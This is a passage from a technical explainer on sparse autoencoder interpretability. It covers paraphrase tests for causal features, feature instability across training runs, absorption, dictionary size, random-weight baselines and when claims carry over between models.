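| Text | Feature for cause and effect | Feature for "because" | Feature for a sequence of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blossom died because frost came overnight. | Fires | Fires | Fires |
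| Frost came overnight, so the blossom died. | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Frost came overnight. The blossom died. | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Nine is odd because two does not divide it. | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| The postman came. The blossom died. | Silent | Silent | Fires |

The second text reverses the order in which the two events appear but keeps the relation. The third drops the connective, so the reader has to infer the cause. The fourth uses "because" for a mathematical reason, and the fifth describes two events with no apparent link.

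Swapping cause and effect also tests whether a feature represents causation in general or frost as the cause. "Frost came overnight because the blossom died" still asserts a cause, however odd, so only the general feature should fire on it. The test needs hundreds of such sets about different subjects, with some wordings kept out of the search for candidate features, because Ding and Zhang's probe did much worse on wordings it was not trained on.

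Finally, the researcher would ablate the feature while the model reads "Frost came overnight. The blossom died." and then ask "What killed the blossom?" and "When did the frost come?" If the model uses the feature for the causal link, it should get worse at answering the first question but not the second, and ablating random features of similar strength should not have the same effect.

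## Reliability across tasks, models and dictionaries

A feature that passed the frost test would have passed it only in one model, with one dictionary and on one collection of texts. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that the model itself has a feature for cause and effect. Whether such a claim is justified depends on how much the results change with different texts, training runs, dictionaries or models.

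### Unfamiliar text

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help a probe detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B when the text differs from the probe's training data. They expected SAEs to do well because an ordinary probe can learn accidental patterns in its training data, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have to rely on the concept itself.

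The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's safeguards. Other prompts made a harmless request about a harmful text, such as counting its words, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising violent vocabulary. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless requests.

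An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

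Part of the problem is that the SAE discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as the relevant concepts, in which case training a sparse probe would not particularly favor the right features.

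SAEs did help the researchers clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave basic SAE research a lower priority, but still considered them useful for exploring datasets and unexplained behaviour. The team's test covered only one task, but Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs had no consistent advantage over simple baselines on 113 datasets.

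### A new training run

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

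By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

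Features that appear in only one run can still be easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same feature.

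In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature recurred in the other runs. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of those runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the study compared only decoder directions. With longer training, the share of unstable features levelled off at around 8%.

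The researchers removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and substituted the result for the real activation. Removing unstable features hurt the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features were also more often about spelling or formatting. Of their automatic descriptions, 39% mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

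However, different runs can describe the same part of the activation space with different directions, so unstable features are not simply noise. Suppose one run learns the three arrows from the superposition example, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and another learns the same arrows reversed. Either set can reconstruct any vector in the plane without negative activations. The vector (1, 0) is a single feature in the first run and the sum of (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) in the second. Yet no arrow from one run has a similarity above 0.5 with any arrow from the other, so no feature counts as shared.

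Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Features for the independent directions recurred in nearly every run, while those for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. They note that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same origin.

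### Splitting and absorption

Changing a dictionary's size can also change what its features mean. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace a broad one from a smaller dictionary. For example, an SAE may have one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This is usually harmless, because researchers can find both features and use them together.

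*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a more serious problem. The researchers studied first letters because the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and compared SAE features at the word's position with a linear probe for each letter.

In one SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. Another feature, 1085, fired on "short" instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly:

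feature 6510 on a typical S word: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

feature 1085 on "short": 5 × 0.12 = 0.6

The two features therefore added about the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating feature 1085, the feature for "short", reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it, so the feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

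The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has (0, 1), so the activation for the word "short" is (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each property needs both features at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs only that feature, at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the second solution, in which the "starts with S" feature stays silent on "short".

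Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one property is always present when another is. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one.

They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature replaces it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

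Absorption complicates the search for logical and causal features. A negation feature might not fire on "unwilling" because the feature for that word already includes the negation. A paraphrase test would then count against the label "negation", even if the model represents negation the same way in both sentences. A researcher can check for absorption by looking for a more specific feature that fires instead and testing whether it contains the negation direction.

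### Whether a dictionary finds basic units

Splitting and absorption raise the question of whether any dictionary size is the right one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. The researchers trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

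Completeness can be tested by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. A feature with new information should improve the reconstruction, while a feature whose information the smaller SAE already has should make it worse, because that information is counted twice. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. By this measure, 657 of the features in the 1,536-feature SAE were new compared with the SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

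Larger SAEs also contained combinations of simpler features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine features, one for each combination, so only one fires. The larger SAE is sparser but contains no new information.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, words starting with "E" and a few other topics. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the parts and five options for the original feature, it picked the right one 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

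The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the original features were not just sums of these parts. Still, the results are evidence against a single correct dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Evidence that common features recur

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that SAEs can vary in all these ways and still find real units. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and assume that a fixed set of "atomic" features makes up every activation, with only a few present at a time. They then prove that a sufficiently good sparse dictionary recovers the most common atoms first. Atom i is certain to be in a dictionary of size m if

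pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the atom's frequency, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant. The dictionary must also allow a suitable number of active features. The guarantee can be weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than this.

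Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features of a small SAE recur in every larger one | 69% to 73% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 did |
| SAEs trained on different data share features | 26% to 59% were shared, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
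| Large SAEs contain both general and specific features | Recovery was best at the two largest sizes for word prefixes, places and species |

The third result suggests that some feature splitting may come from forcing an SAE to use too few features at once. An SAE with 512 features had one that fired on nearly all words starting with "a". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature fired on only 24% of words starting with "ab" and 34% of those starting with "ap", because narrower features fired instead. At still larger sizes, a general feature for "a" returned. The dip in coverage disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones.

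These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to recur, and Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones. A different dictionary may therefore still contain a feature for a common property but will often lack one for a rare property.

Peng and colleagues tested two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. They did not test the activations that a language model computes at each token as it generates text. Their results show which features recur, but do not show that any model uses them.

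### Other layers, models and SAE families

A feature that recurs in another dictionary may still have a different effect when ablated. Cho, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), using features for single words, whose meaning is easy to check. They covered six models and three families of SAEs: GemmaScope and LlamaScope, which are public collections for Gemma and Llama models, and a family that uses BatchTopK, a version of TopK that shares its limit on active features across many tokens.

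The researchers ablated each single-word feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the logit of its word. They did the same with random features of similar strength. Ablating the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 layers, though many of the effects were small. The average drop was 0.06 for nouns other than names, which made up about half of the features, and 0.52 for numbers.

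The effect of ablation depended on the layer. With GemmaScope features in Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Ablations in early layers caused more disruption in the layers that followed. This pattern is partly expected, because a late feature writes almost directly to the output and the model has few layers left to compensate. A small change in the answer after an ablation in layer 3 is therefore weak evidence of how much a similar feature matters in layer 20.

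Reliability also depended on the model. GemmaScope features had a significant effect in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B but in only 9 of 26 in Gemma-3-1B. Other methods also gave mixed results across models. In the PropLogic-MI experiments, four models processed facts, expressions and questions in broadly the same order across their layers. However, swapping an intermediate step with J-lens worked less often on Claude Haiku 4.5 than on two larger Claude models.

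To compare SAE families, Cho and colleagues checked whether the word remained prominent in the logit lens right after the ablation. With LlamaScope, the word's rank stayed within twice its earlier value for 96% to 98% of features, so the rest of the activation seemed to contain the same information. With GemmaScope on the Gemma 2 models, this was true for 62% to 71% of features. But the full tests of LlamaScope used only Llama-based models, so the difference could come from the models rather than the SAEs.

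Comparisons within one model are more informative. For 627 matched words in two Gemma models, ablating the BatchTopK feature affected later layers more than ablating the GemmaScope feature. The activation function alone does not seem to explain this. When Cho and colleagues compared SAEs in one layer that differed only in that function, the JumpReLU features (the type GemmaScope uses) had a larger effect than the TopK features. They suspect other parts of the training procedure, such as the data or the dictionary size, and recommend repeating an ablation when switching to a different SAE family.

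### Random baselines

Results can also agree across settings for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. These models cannot predict text, so their features cannot reflect learned reasoning or knowledge.

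A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then judged from the descriptions which words activated them. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so that "dog" no longer had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance.

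A possible explanation, suggested by the control, is that a random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, which is enough for an SAE to learn features for individual words. Features in the random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range. An SAE on a random model could therefore contain a feature for "because" with an accurate label, so such a label doesn't show that a model has learned anything about causes.

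Other tests can have the same weakness. The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better for editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Checking whether features recur between runs is a more discriminating test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although many features still had descriptions that predicted well where they fired.

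### When a claim carries over

These comparisons all find some agreement and some change, so researchers need a way to decide which claims hold in a new setting. Joshi and colleagues propose stating every claim in causal inference terms. The researcher first names the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. For a negation feature, this could be the change in the share of correct translations after the feature is ablated. The claim "the model represents negation" is too vague to measure. The researcher then names the class of interventions the claim covers, because ablating a feature and steering with it at five times its normal strength can give different results.

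The third step is to identify the other explanations that fit the evidence equally well, a set Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. In the example with the reversed arrows, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so we cannot tell from reconstruction which one the model uses. Both dictionaries give the same plane, however, so a claim about the plane carries over from one run to the other, unlike a claim about a single arrow.

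More data of the same kind may not narrow down what a feature represents. For example, if a text's tone and topic always change together in the data, no amount of it can show which of them the feature represents. The test for a cause-effect feature therefore varies the word "because" separately from the causal relation.

Even a well-defined effect can differ between settings. Suppose, as an invented example, that ablating a feature lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on questions that contain "not" and by 2 points on questions that express negation in other ways. If 90% of the test questions contain "not", the average drop is

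0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = 18.2 points

In a new set where only 20% do, the expected drop is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6 points

The average effect is less than a third as large, even though the feature is the same. The second figure is a sound prediction only if the effect on each kind of question stays the same and the two sets do not differ in any other relevant way. Researchers in causal inference study such conditions under the name transportability.

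This kind of prediction is much harder when the model changes, since there is usually no reason to assume that either effect stays the same. The same is true when the layer or SAE family changes, given Cho and colleagues' results. In these cases the researcher has to repeat the intervention. The table lists checks for the main sources of error.

| Check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Test on new kinds of text, alongside an ordinary probe | The feature follows an accidental pattern in the original data |
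| Train the SAE again from different starting weights | The direction is one of many that would do equally well |
| Compare smaller and larger dictionaries | The feature is a fragment or a combination of others |
| Look for cases where the feature should fire but does not | A more specific feature has absorbed part of the concept |
| Insert cue words into unrelated text | The feature responds to a word, not to the reasoning |
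| Repeat the ablation in other layers, models and SAE families | The effect is specific to one setting |
| Train an SAE on a model with random weights | The label reflects the input text, not anything the model learned |
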